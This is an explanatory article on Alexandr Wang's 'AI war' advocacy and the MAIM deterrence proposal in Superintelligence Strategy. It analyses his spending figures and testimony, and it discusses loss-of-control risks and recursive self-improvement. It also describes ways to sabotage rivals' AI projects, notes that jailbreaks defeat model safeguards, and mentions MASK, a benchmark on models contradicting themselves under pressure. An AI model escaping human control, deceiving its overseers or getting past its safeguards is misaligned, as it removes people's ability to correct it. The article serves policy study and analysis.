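# Alexandr Wang on AI, war and superintelligence, 2018 to 2026

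## Scale AI and Wang's case for an AI war, 2018 to 2023

Alexandr Wang, born in 1997, is an American entrepreneur who co-founded the data company Scale AI in 2016 and has led Meta's work on superintelligence since June 2025. In 2022 and 2023 he argued, in print, on stage and before Congress, that the United States was in an AI war with China and had to win it. In a paper he co-wrote in March 2025, he warned that any state that tried to dominate AI would invite sabotage from its rivals, and in November 2026 he warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligent systems. His views may have changed, but any judgement about that has to start from his early statements, which are more specific, and in places more cautious, than their titles suggest.

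Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". In 2022 and 2023, Wang mostly talked about nearer-term AI, such as software that could find a tank in a satellite picture, steer a drone or summarize reports for a commander.

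### What Scale AI sold

Most modern AI systems learn from examples. A program that has to spot pedestrians in camera footage needs many pictures in which somebody has already drawn a box around each pedestrian. Drawing these boxes is a simple form of data labelling. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, people instead write sample answers or pick the better of two, and the developer trains the model further on the results. Developers pay specialist firms to do this work because it is slow, needs many people, and must be done carefully to keep the model from learning the labellers' mistakes. Scale started by labelling data for self-driving-car programmes. By December 2023, its customers included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to Wang's (2023) *Written Statement* to a Senate forum on AI and national security.

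The Pentagon had far more footage than its analysts could watch, and Scale pursued the business. The Washington Post's *ScaleAI wants to arm USA in AI warfare* describes the company "aggressively pitching itself" as the military's helper against China. In September 2020 the Army Research Laboratory hired Scale to work on annotated datasets. HigherGov, a database of federal procurement records, lists the contract at $90.9 million at award, with $105.6 million eventually obligated.

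In January 2022 Scale AI announced its selection for a better-known deal, a "$249 million-ceiling" agreement with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's AI office, to develop ways of testing and evaluating AI. The deal was worth much less than that figure suggests. Such agreements only set the terms on which agencies may place orders later, and JAIC awarded them to 79 vendors. One of the others, DataRobot (2022), announced the same ceiling in February. As of April 2025 HigherGov still listed no money obligated to Scale under its agreement.

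Wang's speeches mention two later products. Donovan, which Scale launched in May 2023, is a decision-support platform built on language models that works with the government's own data. Wang called it the first large language model on a classified US government network. Scale also collected, curated and labelled data for the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle, an unmanned vehicle meant for reconnaissance and similar jobs, and helped test its navigation and vision software. Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle* reports that the Army has since cancelled its plans to buy the vehicles and instead wants autonomy software that works on many platforms. Scale's defence business survived the cancellation, and Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports a contract five times the size of one the company had received eight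 months earlier.

### Los Alamos, China and the essay

Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where both his parents worked at the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He has told this story at nearly every public appearance. In July 2023 testimony, published by the House Armed Services Committee as *Man and Machine* (2024), he said that his parents "worked on the technology that defined the last era of warfare". In a 2023 TED talk he described their field, more mildly, as plasma fluid dynamics. He uses the story to argue that nuclear weapons gave the United States its leadership after 1945 and gave the world an unusually long peace, that AI is the next technology of that importance, and that the peace will therefore hold only if America leads again.

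The second formative episode was a trip to China at an investor's invitation. *Mobilizing A.I.'s Infantry*, a Forbes profile (Cai, 2023), dates the trip to 2018 and describes Wang hearing impressive talks by engineers who avoided any mention of what their AI was for. Wang dates it to 2019 and has described its lesson more bluntly. He told Congress that he had seen "firsthand" how seriously the Chinese Communist Party took military AI, and told the Senate forum that he had watched China use computer vision to suppress its own people. He said he came home convinced that Scale had to support the American military.

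Despite that conviction, Wang pushed through a deal with the Chinese-owned video app TikTok when he was 25, according to Forbes, which cited unnamed sources. Executives had objected because they feared for the company's government work.

Wang set out his full case in November 2022 in *The AI War and How to Win It*, an essay on his Substack newsletter. It begins by claiming that whoever wins at AI this decade will dominate economically and militarily for the next fifty years. Wang predicts that in less than ten years AI will plan and direct combat, and swarms of cheap autonomous drones will make aircraft carriers into "giant targets". He then lists seven "facts" about China: Beijing's 2017 AI plan describes a chance to leapfrog; China spends a far larger share of its military budget on AI; it wins many Washington wargames; it leads in computer vision and is at most a year behind in language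 models; it spreads disinformation in Taiwan; it has used facial recognition against the Uyghurs; and it may invade Taiwan within five years.

The evidence behind the list is uneven. The computer-vision claim is the best supported, because Chinese companies and universities held the top five places on a standard image-recognition leaderboard and four of the top five in a contest to detect objects in hazy aerial photographs. The wargames are weaker support for a case about AI, since Wang concedes that China's wins in them "isn't even because of AI" and attributes them to intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare and to unsuitable American hardware. The claim of a one-year gap in language models rests on a Chinese model from August 2022 that beat OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 was by then two years old, so the comparison fits a two-year gap about as well.

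The essay also extrapolates from games to war. It treats AI's victories in chess, Go and poker, and the human-level play of a system called CICERO at the board game Diplomacy, as a preview of an AI that outthinks any general. Unlike wars, games have fixed rules and allow millions of practice rounds, and the essay does not explain how an AI warfighter would overcome these differences.

Wang took the same case to a wider audience in a TED talk, *War, AI and the New Global Arms Race* (2023). It opens with drone swarms, unmanned fighter jets, deepfakes and attacks on satellites, which he calls "super intelligent weapons of terror". He uses the phrase loosely, since these are all weapons that people or states would use on each other, and none is a superintelligence in the sense of the 2025 paper. He predicted that AI would be the "dominant force" in warfare within ten years, and said America lagged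 because the military threw away its data and technology companies had come to regard government work as taboo. His main example was Ukraine, which had held off a much larger army with "drones, AI based targeting and image intelligence and Javelin missiles". It is hard to say how much of that was AI; the Javelin is a guided anti-tank missile from the 1990s. Scale's own contribution was more modest and easier to check. Its algorithm assessed damage across more than 2,000 square kilometres around three Ukrainian cities and identified over 370,000 structures, and the company gave the dataset away.

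### The plan for "AI overmatch"

Wang calls the goal AI overmatch, meaning an overwhelming American military advantage in AI. The essay had four recommendations for achieving it. The plan he presented to a House Armed Services subcommittee on July 18, 2023, had five parts.

The first part was investment. The essay had proposed spending a quarter of the defence budget on AI-enabled capabilities by 2032; in the opening statement to Congress, Wang asked for more money but did not repeat the target. The second part was "data supremacy", a central repository for the Pentagon's data, labelled so that models could learn from it. The third was testing and evaluation, to check that systems were accurate, reliable and in keeping with the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI. Fourth, Wang wanted Congress to fund new "pathfinder" projects, because by his count the Pentagon had begun none since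 Project Maven, its 2017 effort to apply AI to drone footage. The last part was rapid training of the defence workforce.

Testing is the only item on this list that is missing from the essay, in which Wang urges the Pentagon to "stop experimenting with AI" and build production systems. His company, Scale, had nonetheless won its place in the testing agreement ten months before the essay appeared. Scale sold labelled data, testing and a finished military product, Donovan, so several parts of the plan would have brought it customers. That does not make the plan wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the claims the plan rests on.

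The most important of those is about data. "Data is actually the ammunition in an AI war," Wang told the subcommittee. He argued that commercial language models would do badly at military tasks because they learn from the internet, which contains almost no military data. The side with the most sensor data from ships, aircraft and vehicles can train the best military models, and America has the largest fleet. He told Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, that China's surveillance of its own citizens would be "of very limited help" for this. The problem, he told Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, was that American data ended up on hard drives that somebody then overwrote or left in a closet. If America fixed this, he said, its advantage could be "insurmountable".

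Wang said repeatedly at the hearing that the whole Defense Department generates 22 terabytes of data a day. His December statement instead gives that number as the output of one Air Force intelligence activity as of 2017. The department's real total must therefore be larger, which helps his case, but he had no current figure for it, and he cited no source for his assertion that the Chinese military generates far less. Twenty-two terabytes is also not much data, since it fits on one large commercial hard drive. The amount matters less than whether the recordings show things a model needs to learn, and Wang offered the subcommittee no evidence that they do.

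### What he told Congress

In the summer of 2023, Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who became Washington's AI whisperer* described Wang as a familiar face in the capital since well before ChatGPT. The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican and a China hawk, opened the hearing by saying that AI might make war more destructive, keep soldiers out of danger, or produce machines that "go beyond our ability to control them". The members returned to the third possibility several times, so the transcript is a fairly good record of what Wang then thought of it.

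Khanna said Elon Musk had told him and Gallagher that AGI was five or six years away, and asked the witnesses what they thought. "AGI is an ill-defined concept," Wang replied. When Gallagher pressed him for a definition, he offered AI that is "generally intelligent in the way that humans are", and objected that current systems still had trouble with things like basic math. He called the idea "enticing" and much discussed in Silicon Valley, but said it should not meaningfully affect how the country pursued economic and military leadership. He said predictions of when it would arrive were "often a way to sort of distract from the current conversation". The other two witnesses, Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute and Haniyeh Mahmoudian of DataRobot, both called the five-year timeline "aspirational". Wang did not predict whether AGI was near or far off.

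Gaetz asked about China. Musk had argued that an AI that took over government would threaten Beijing too, making the two countries natural partners. Wang thought it "a stretch to say we are on the same team on this issue". He said China had used the last generation of AI to build a state-funded facial-recognition industry to suppress the Uyghurs, and he expected it to use newer systems the same way. This is a good reason to distrust the Chinese government, but it does not fully answer Musk's argument, because a regime can use AI for repression and still fear losing control of it, perhaps more than most regimes do. Wang did not say whether he thought the Communist Party had that fear.

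He was less gloomy about the race than he had been in the essay or the TED talk. He said at one point that morning that America had "clearly raced ahead" in language models, and at another that the field was "a jump ball". He listed talent and chips as American advantages, and told William Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, that free speech was another, because Chinese censors would hold back a technology they could not fully control. He warned that Chinese companies had bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips that year, and asked for vigilance on export controls.

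Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether AI would spread as nuclear weapons had, slowly and to few countries. Wang said that its impact would be "similar to nuclear weaponry" but that it was "likely to be ubiquitous". AI is useful in every military function, so nobody can restrict it as a single weapon, and the United Arab Emirates had just released the weights of its Falcon 40B model for anyone to download. He expected the technology to reach nearly everyone in some form. He again found reassurance in data, because military uses would still need models trained on military data. At this point he proposed nothing to stop the spread. When Khanna asked whether some AI should require clearances, as nuclear technology does, Wang answered that classification rules already covered models trained on secret data and that he didn't know "if we need to build even more on that".

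Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked the witnesses what kept them up at night. Wang first named Chinese drone swarms and radar jamming, and then American systems going into service "without proper guardrails". To prevent this, he proposed testing every system against the department's ethical principles as a standard part of buying it. When Gallagher asked him to explain AI to his 96-year-old grandmother, Wang said the nation had to protect its citizens from the dangers of AI and protect democracy by staying ahead.

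Gaetz asked him to follow up with the core principles of such a testing regime. In his written reply in the hearing record, Wang promised to work on a "comprehensive, risk-based" framework but named no principles. His Senate statement that December was more concrete. He asked Congress to require testing before deployment, with stricter tests for riskier uses, and to spend $100 million on testing. He also announced a new Scale laboratory to develop the methods. The tests were meant to catch poor quality, bias and breaches of the Pentagon's principles. One of those principles, that AI be "governable", requires that people be able to switch off a system that misbehaves, but Wang did not single it out.

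## The January 2025 advertisement and Wang's lobbying that spring

On January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post. It consisted of one sentence, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", and a QR code linking to a letter with a five-point plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Wang had been a guest at the inauguration and thought the moment was right. He said of the new administration, "They're listening," as quoted by Albergotti (2025) in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*.

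### The letter

In the letter, which Scale AI posted on its website, Wang tells Trump that America is in "a new kind of technological arms race". He writes that Chinese models were more than a year behind in 2023 and no longer are. His 2022 essay put the gap at a year at most, so either the gap had widened by 2023 or one of the estimates was wrong.

Wang's first recommendation is that federal AI spending should look more like industry's, and then exceed China's. He writes that the leading technology companies put about 60% of their AI investment into compute (the chips and data centres that models run on), 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the US government puts roughly 90% into algorithms. He told Albergotti that by algorithms he meant things like academic and theoretical research. He gives no source for either split, and the two are hard to compare, because a company that sells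 a chatbot has to pay for the data centres that run it, whereas governments fund research partly because companies do too little of it. Scale would also stand to win a lot of business if the government spent 30% of its AI money on data.

Wang then turns to the workforce, citing estimates of up to 50 million new jobs by 2030 and asking for a task force to review every regulation that affects AI workers. Scale had an interest in this review too, since it relied on hundreds of thousands of contractors. He also asks for executive action to make all federal agencies "AI-ready" by 2027, which mostly means getting their data into a form that models can use. Finally, he asks for a plan within a hundred days to give America the cheapest electricity in the world.

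The last recommendation is headed "Ensure safety without stifling innovation". Wang favours rules for particular sectors and uses over a general AI law, and wants agencies to check existing rules for gaps. He also supports testing frontier models (the most capable ones) for "unforeseen risks", with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developing the standards. He was blunter about priorities when he told Albergotti, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

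The letter is about winning a war but contains little about warfare, unlike the 2022 essay, which was about drone swarms and aircraft carriers. None of the letter's five recommendations concerns a weapon, and most are procurement or industrial policy. Wang mentions neither superintelligence nor the possibility that people could lose control of AI.

### How much does China spend?

The letter's most alarming statistic is that China's government outspends America's "by about 10 times on AI implementation and adoption". Wang had been making similar spending comparisons for over two years, and they aren't very reliable.

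In his November 2022 essay, Wang wrote that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, spent $1.6–2.7 billion on AI out of a 2020 budget of $178 billion, while the Pentagon spent $0.8–1.3 billion out of $693 billion. By these figures, the PLA spent about twice as much on AI as the Pentagon and about eight times as large a share of its budget, which Wang rounded to ten. Defense One (2023) reported that at the July 2023 hearing he put the Chinese share at "one to two percent", although his own figures give at most 1.5%.

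The Chinese figures come from *Harnessed Lightning*, a study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They searched 18,354 public Chinese military equipment contracts from 2020 and found that 343 (1.9%) involved AI or autonomy. That share of the PLA's roughly $86 billion equipment budget is $1.6 billion. This estimate assumes that AI contracts are about as large as other contracts. Fedasiuk and colleagues treat it as a lower limit because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. The $2.7 billion is an earlier CSET study's upper limit for spending on defence-related AI research in 2018, calculated using a different method.

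Fedasiuk and colleagues use the same range as Wang but conclude that Chinese military spending on AI was "likely on par" with American spending. They list a further $1.7–3.5 billion that the Pentagon spent on unmanned and autonomous systems, which Wang leaves out. This matters because 121 of the 343 Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. Wang also divides by China's 2020 budget, while the $1.6 billion estimate rests on the 2021 budget of $209 billion. Correcting for both makes a large difference:

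| Comparison | China | United States | China's spending relative to US | China's budget share relative to US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's figures | $1.6–2.7bn of $178bn | $0.8–1.3bn of $693bn | about 2 times | about 8 times |
| With China's 2021 budget | $1.6–2.7bn of $209bn | $0.8–1.3bn of $693bn | about 2 times | just under 7 times |
| Also counting US unmanned and autonomous systems | $1.6–2.7bn of $209bn | $2.5–4.8bn of $693bn | about 0.6 times | about 2 times |

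The last row is rough, since some of those American systems, like some of the Chinese ones, may contain little AI. China probably did spend a larger share of its military budget on AI, and Wang's argument that the Pentagon is slow to change depends most on that claim. The study he relied on gives little support to his claim that China was also ahead "in absolute terms".

The second comparison, that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI tools, is worse. TIME reported that Wang made it at the July 2023 hearing, and he gave the numbers in his December 2023 statement: $14.75 billion by China's "government", against a US federal request of $5.5 billion. But CGTN's *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023) reports that the market research firm IDC had forecast exactly $14.75 billion in spending for China's whole AI industry that year. So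 Wang apparently compared spending by all Chinese buyers, including private companies, with the US federal budget alone. Gao's *China's spending on AI systems will pass $26.7 billion by 2026* notes that IDC ranked China's AI market second to America's, so comparing the two whole markets would have shown the United States spending more. The $5.5 billion figure is more accurate. Wang cites the law firm Pillsbury for it, and although Pillsbury gives no total, the agency figures it lists add up to about $5.3 billion.

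There is no source to check for the 2025 figure of "about 10 times". The Biden administration asked for up to $3 billion for federal agencies' use of AI in fiscal 2025, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration requests $3B for federal AI application development, procurement and integration*. A tenfold gap would therefore imply that the Chinese government was spending around $30 billion. The Next Web (2019) reported that CSET researchers thought it "highly unlikely" that China was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI research and development. That estimate is old and concerns research, not adoption, so it doesn't refute Wang. Still, he had put the gap at three times only eighteen months before the letter, and his earlier "10x" was a ratio of military budget shares.

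### A cool reception in Doha

On February 23 Wang defended the slogan before a less friendly audience at Web Summit Qatar, a technology conference in Doha. His interviewer, Felix Salmon of Axios, asked for a show of hands on whether America must win the AI war. Fewer than six people agreed, according to Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025), and almost everyone else who voted disagreed. TRT World's *America's AI war* (2025), a hostile account from a Turkish broadcaster, reports two hands in favour.

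Salmon asked what America was fighting for. Wang answered that nearly every country would end up building its AI on either American or Chinese technology, and that the critical question was which ideologies came with it. Salmon brought up Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance and asked whether a country in the Middle East or Africa had a good option. According to TRT World, Wang replied that American technology was better and closer to the values of free speech. He also conceded that AI should reflect cultural differences between countries. The same day, the Qatari government signed a five-year agreement to use Scale's tools in public services.

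### After *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in early March, warned that a bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage. That month Scale sent the White House its advice on a national AI plan under four headings: Protect, Promote, Unleash and Innovate. Under "Protect", Scale recommended enforcing existing export controls better and reviewing them before adding new ones. On April 9 Wang testified before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. His testimony had no "Protect" heading, and its first heading was "Dominate". Iyer (2025), in *Transcript*, lists Eric Schmidt, Wang's co-author on *Superintelligence Strategy*, among the other witnesses.

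The word is an odd choice five weeks after such a paper, but Wang meant something fairly narrow by it. In *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, Wang (2025) quotes Trump's policy of "global AI dominance" and then asks for data: a National AI Data Reserve to hold all relevant government data, money to keep filling it, and possibly tax credits for companies. A government could do all of this without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. The statement contains nothing about superintelligence, AGI or sabotage.

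Wang's race language was as strong as ever. He called the AI contest with China "a neck-and-neck race", with China ahead on data, America ahead on compute, and the two tied on algorithms. In January he had stressed that the US government had far more data than the Chinese Communist Party in many areas, and that falling behind was "a choice". Now he pointed to China's seven new data-annotation bases and its subsidies for data work. He also said that the PLA had issued 81 contracts to language-model companies in the first half of 2024, but judging by its headline, the news story he cited is about China's public sector in general.

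On safety, he repeated the letter's requests for sector rules and a review of gaps. He also asked for more resources for NIST and a single federal standard, complaining that there were more than 700 state AI bills in 2024. He compared AI to a laptop, saying the government punishes people who use one for hacking but does not regulate the laptop. The comparison is reasonable for misuse, but it doesn't address an AI system that does harm nobody asked it to do, which is what people who worry about loss of control have in mind. Wang came closest to that worry when he said AI "should always work for us, not the other way around".

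He spoke more freely on May 1 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In CSIS's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), a transcript of the event, he recalls that people found his views "quite hawkish" in 2022 and 2023, and says that they are now "somewhat mainstream". He also said there "might be some winner-take-all sort of dynamic" in the race, because AI systems that are improving quickly will keep improving at a dramatic rate. This is closer to the paper's concerns than anything in the letter, but he treated it as a reason to win and did not mention the danger. He joked that when people in Washington called AI a Manhattan Project-level effort, he could tell them he grew up there. He did not mention that he had just co-written a paper arguing against a Manhattan Project for AGI.

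In January Wang told Albergotti that a country's computing capacity would be "directly related" to the strength of its AI. By May he thought this was too simple, because the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had matched American models with far fewer chips. When the interviewer asked about export controls, he called the topic complicated and did not say whether he wanted them tighter or looser.

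His timelines for AGI had shortened too, but before the paper. In 2023 he had called AGI ill-defined and declined to predict it. Two days after the advertisement, he said it would take two to four years, in a CNBC interview that the blogger paserbyp (2025) reposted. So Wang seems to have expected AGI around the end of Trump's term or sooner, but still left it out of his letter to Trump. At CSIS he gave no date, but he said that he and other researchers had once expected AI to take thirty to fifty years to beat the best competitive programmers and mathematicians, and that it had taken less than ten.

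Much of what Wang told CSIS about safety concerned testing. He described running models through huge numbers of simulated tasks and then monitoring them in use, which he called a prerequisite for adopting AI widely. The US AI Safety Institute had chosen Scale in February as its first outside evaluator. Wang defended such institutes against their reputation as "cells of doomers", saying they were becoming a testing network through which America could set global standards. In early June he was still calling the race "neck and neck", with China ahead on data (Combs, 2025, *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang says US is trailing China on data*).

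### Is there a race to win?

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, opens a long attack on the idea behind Wang's advertisement by describing the ad. It argues partly that companies have invoked China out of self-interest, to get defence contracts, looser regulation and public money. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Scale fits this pattern, though the $249 million that Transformer credits it with was only the deal's maximum value. Wang's spending figures are slanted in his favour, but he could be both self-interested and right about China.

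The more important criticism is that the race story gets Chinese policy wrong. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state-led AGI project would require. Chinese planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine and want to spread it through the economy.

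This is a good argument against people who warn of a Chinese dash for AGI, but Wang's letter was about adoption, which Transformer agrees matters a great deal to Beijing. American Affairs similarly describes Chinese leaders organizing "the many arms of the state" behind the AI industry. The criticism is stronger against Wang's winner-take-all remark. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that models are quickly becoming commodities, and cites 2025 data from the coding tool Cursor in which the top model changed nearly every month. That evidence about 2025 models doesn't rule out that a system able to improve itself would behave differently.

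The best defense of Wang gives up the idea that the AI race has a finish line but keeps the claim that China is a rival. Williams (2025) also expects AI to become a normal technology, "akin to electricity or the internet", but thinks it could still upset the balance of power over decades. The evidence of Chinese military interest is also stronger than it was when Wang made his case in 2022. CSET researchers have since gone through thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, and CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes a "rapid push" to build AI into the Chinese military. This is a decent case for the Pentagon to buy more AI, but a much weaker one for putting leadership ahead of safety, because a contest that lasts for decades leaves time for testing.

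Transformer also raises the concern that talk of a race makes cooperation harder. It reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained about the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance". The participant said such language made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Wang had taken a position similar to the plan's at the April hearing, when he asked Congress to keep China out of the international network of AI safety institutes.

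## What Superintelligence Strategy argues and what its critics answer

On March 5, 2025, six weeks after the advertisement, Wang and two co-authors published *Superintelligence Strategy*. In it, they propose that the great powers deter each other from building superintelligence, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and go on competing in nearly everything else.

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit best known for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired a US government commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that the country was not ready to compete with China. Schmidt and Wang already had similar views on China, so Hendrycks was the less obvious partner for Wang.

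Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks, who was already advising Elon Musk's company xAI, also became an adviser to Scale in November 2024. In January 2025 Scale and the Center for AI Safety published Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic fields. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* announced both the strategy paper and a second joint benchmark, MASK. MASK tests whether a model under pressure will contradict the answers it gives when asked neutrally. None of this shows who proposed the paper or why Wang agreed to it.

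Wang's share of the work is undocumented. The paper has no contribution statement, and its acknowledgements list people at the Center who helped draft it. Hendrycks presented the paper on the day of its release in the No Priors podcast episode *National Security Strategy and AI Evals on the Eve of Superintelligence* (2025), and later co-wrote the main reply to critics. It is therefore safer to treat the paper as a position Wang endorsed than as one he developed.

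### How MAIM would work

The paper's central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. If the United States were close to building a superintelligence, China would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. If the United States kept control of the system, it could invent weapons that China could not counter, such as a missile defence good enough to cancel China's nuclear deterrent. If it lost control, the system might threaten everybody, including China. An American promise to use the system peacefully would not help much, because nobody could enforce it afterwards. The United States would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese project.

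Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that waiting is dangerous because the last stage could go quickly. They worry most about recursive self-improvement, which they call an "intelligence recursion": AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, which then do the same. In an interview for the legal site Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks asks listeners to imagine a company with about 200 researchers suddenly having 100,000, all working around the clock at a hundred times human speed. A lead of a few months, which matters little today, could then become a huge gap in capability.

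*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the ways a threatened state could intervene as a ladder. The state starts with espionage to learn what the rival is building. It then turns to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a model's training so that it performs badly. If that fails, it can launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Above that come missile strikes on data centres, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary, and finally threats against things that have nothing to do with AI. A state could try to protect its project by burying the data centre, but that would be very expensive and add years to a project meant to finish first.

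*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this mutual vulnerability already exists, and most of its advice is about keeping it from turning into a war. It recommends that rivals explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a warning for an all-out attack. It also recommends that states prepare cyberattacks, so that a frightened government has an option other than missiles, and build data centres far from cities. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that a strike on a power plant is much worse if the plant also serves a city. The paper adds that states should learn to tell a destabilizing project from a data centre that merely runs chatbots, through inspections if possible.

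MAIM could still allow superintelligence eventually. Hendrycks said that states might accept a project "much later on" if it had clear benefit-sharing or several governments in charge.

### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

The second part of the strategy is nonproliferation, because the threat of losing data centres deters governments but does little against a terrorist group that wants help making a virus. Hendrycks expects superpowers to cooperate on nonproliferation, as they did on the Biological Weapons Convention, because cheap weapons of mass destruction would let small groups threaten them.

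*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes treating advanced AI chips much as governments treat the materials for nuclear weapons. Governments would license sales, track where each chip goes and look for smuggling, and manufacturers could add firmware that reports a chip's location. Developers would guard the weights of dangerous models against theft. They would also train models to refuse harmful requests and add other safeguards, which the Center for AI Safety compares to the checks that DNA-synthesis companies use to avoid making parts of a bioweapon. These safeguards are the weakest part of the plan. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his review, *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, that no AI system at the time could withstand jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) without becoming much less useful.

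*Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges benefits in releasing the weights of ordinary models. It opposes releasing those of a model that could, for example, give a novice expert-level help with virology, because a developer cannot take weights back after publishing them and users can strip out the safeguards. This position goes well beyond Wang's 2023 testimony, in which he proposed nothing to stop AI from spreading. It is also in tension with the past practice of Meta, his next employer, which had built its reputation in AI partly by publishing weights.

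The third part, on competitiveness, reads much more like Wang's earlier work. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for the American military to adopt AI widely and to have a supply of drones that does not depend on China. It also calls for advanced chip factories in the United States, because Taiwan makes most of the best AI chips and a Chinese invasion could cut off the supply. It favours easier immigration for AI scientists and legal duties for AI agents, including a duty not to lie.

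### The case against an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that under such a program the government would send a large share of the country's AI chips and its best researchers, many of whom are Chinese nationals, to a compound in the desert.

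Nobody could keep such a place secret. Hendrycks said in the Lawfare interview that satellites would see the data centre and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. Soviet spies passed on bomb designs from the original Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, where Wang later grew up. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that China, once it knew about the project, would not wait for an American monopoly or an American accident, and that the project would provoke the kind of attack it was meant to prevent.

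Hendrycks also told Frazier and colleagues that the plan had become less promising because China had nearly caught up. Wang had made a similar point to Trump in January, saying that China was no longer a year behind, but he used it to argue that America should spend more and win. The paper uses it to argue against staking American security on staying ahead.

Superintelligence Strategy also rejects a voluntary moratorium. Supporters of a moratorium want everyone to stop once models show dangerous abilities such as advanced hacking, but armies want those abilities. Without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. MAIM could still produce something close to a moratorium on superintelligence, based on fear of sabotage rather than trust.

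Superintelligence Strategy is harshest about a hands-off policy, which would require no tests, put no export controls on chips and allow the free release of even the most capable models' weights. Supporters of this policy say that regulation would help China win. The paper argues that the policy would give China and terrorists the chips and models directly, and is therefore incoherent as a national security plan.

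Someone who believes in an AI race could accept much of "Superintelligence Strategy" unchanged. Drones, chip factories and military adoption of AI are all ways to compete with China, and export controls slow China down. Wang had already asked Congress for most of these measures. Hendrycks said in March that states could compete as hard as they liked in robotics, chips and drones, as long as they did not race to be first to superintelligence. MAIM allows a country to pursue "winning the AI war" if that only means having the better army and the stronger economy.

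MAIM forbids a race for a monopoly on superintelligence. The United States would have to leave its own largest projects open to Chinese spying and sabotage, because China would be most alarmed by a project it could neither see nor stop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) does not count MAIM as racing, since mutual deterrence slows down both sides. Nobody can consistently hold both that America should build superintelligence first, at any cost, and that it should keep its data centres vulnerable so that China feels safe.

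The paper's security advice is hard to carry out for a related reason. Developers are supposed to protect model weights from terrorists, but rival superpowers must be able to see enough to stay calm. Hendrycks accepts this. In March he said that securing American labs against a superpower's spies would take many years, make the labs less competitive and make the world less stable.

### Seeing what to sabotage

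Eight days after the release, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the think tank RAND published the first major critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubted that either side could know when a rival was close to the dangerous moment. They warned that each would study the other with near paranoia, which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Jason Ross Arnold developed this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but these are imperfect signs of progress. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed little computing power partly because of better algorithms, surprised American officials in January 2025. A state could therefore miss a breakthrough. It could also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project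 and attack needlessly.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja, a colleague at the Center, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that security at most AI labs is so lax that a capable state can learn what it needs. This is a fair description of American labs, and Hendrycks had earlier called the United States "basically an open book". It is less reassuring about China, whose labs Arnold thinks are much harder to infiltrate. And if governments publicly commit to sabotage, a false alarm is more likely to lead to an attack.

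### Red lines

Even a government with excellent spies needs to know what to look for. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. He has said the process would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

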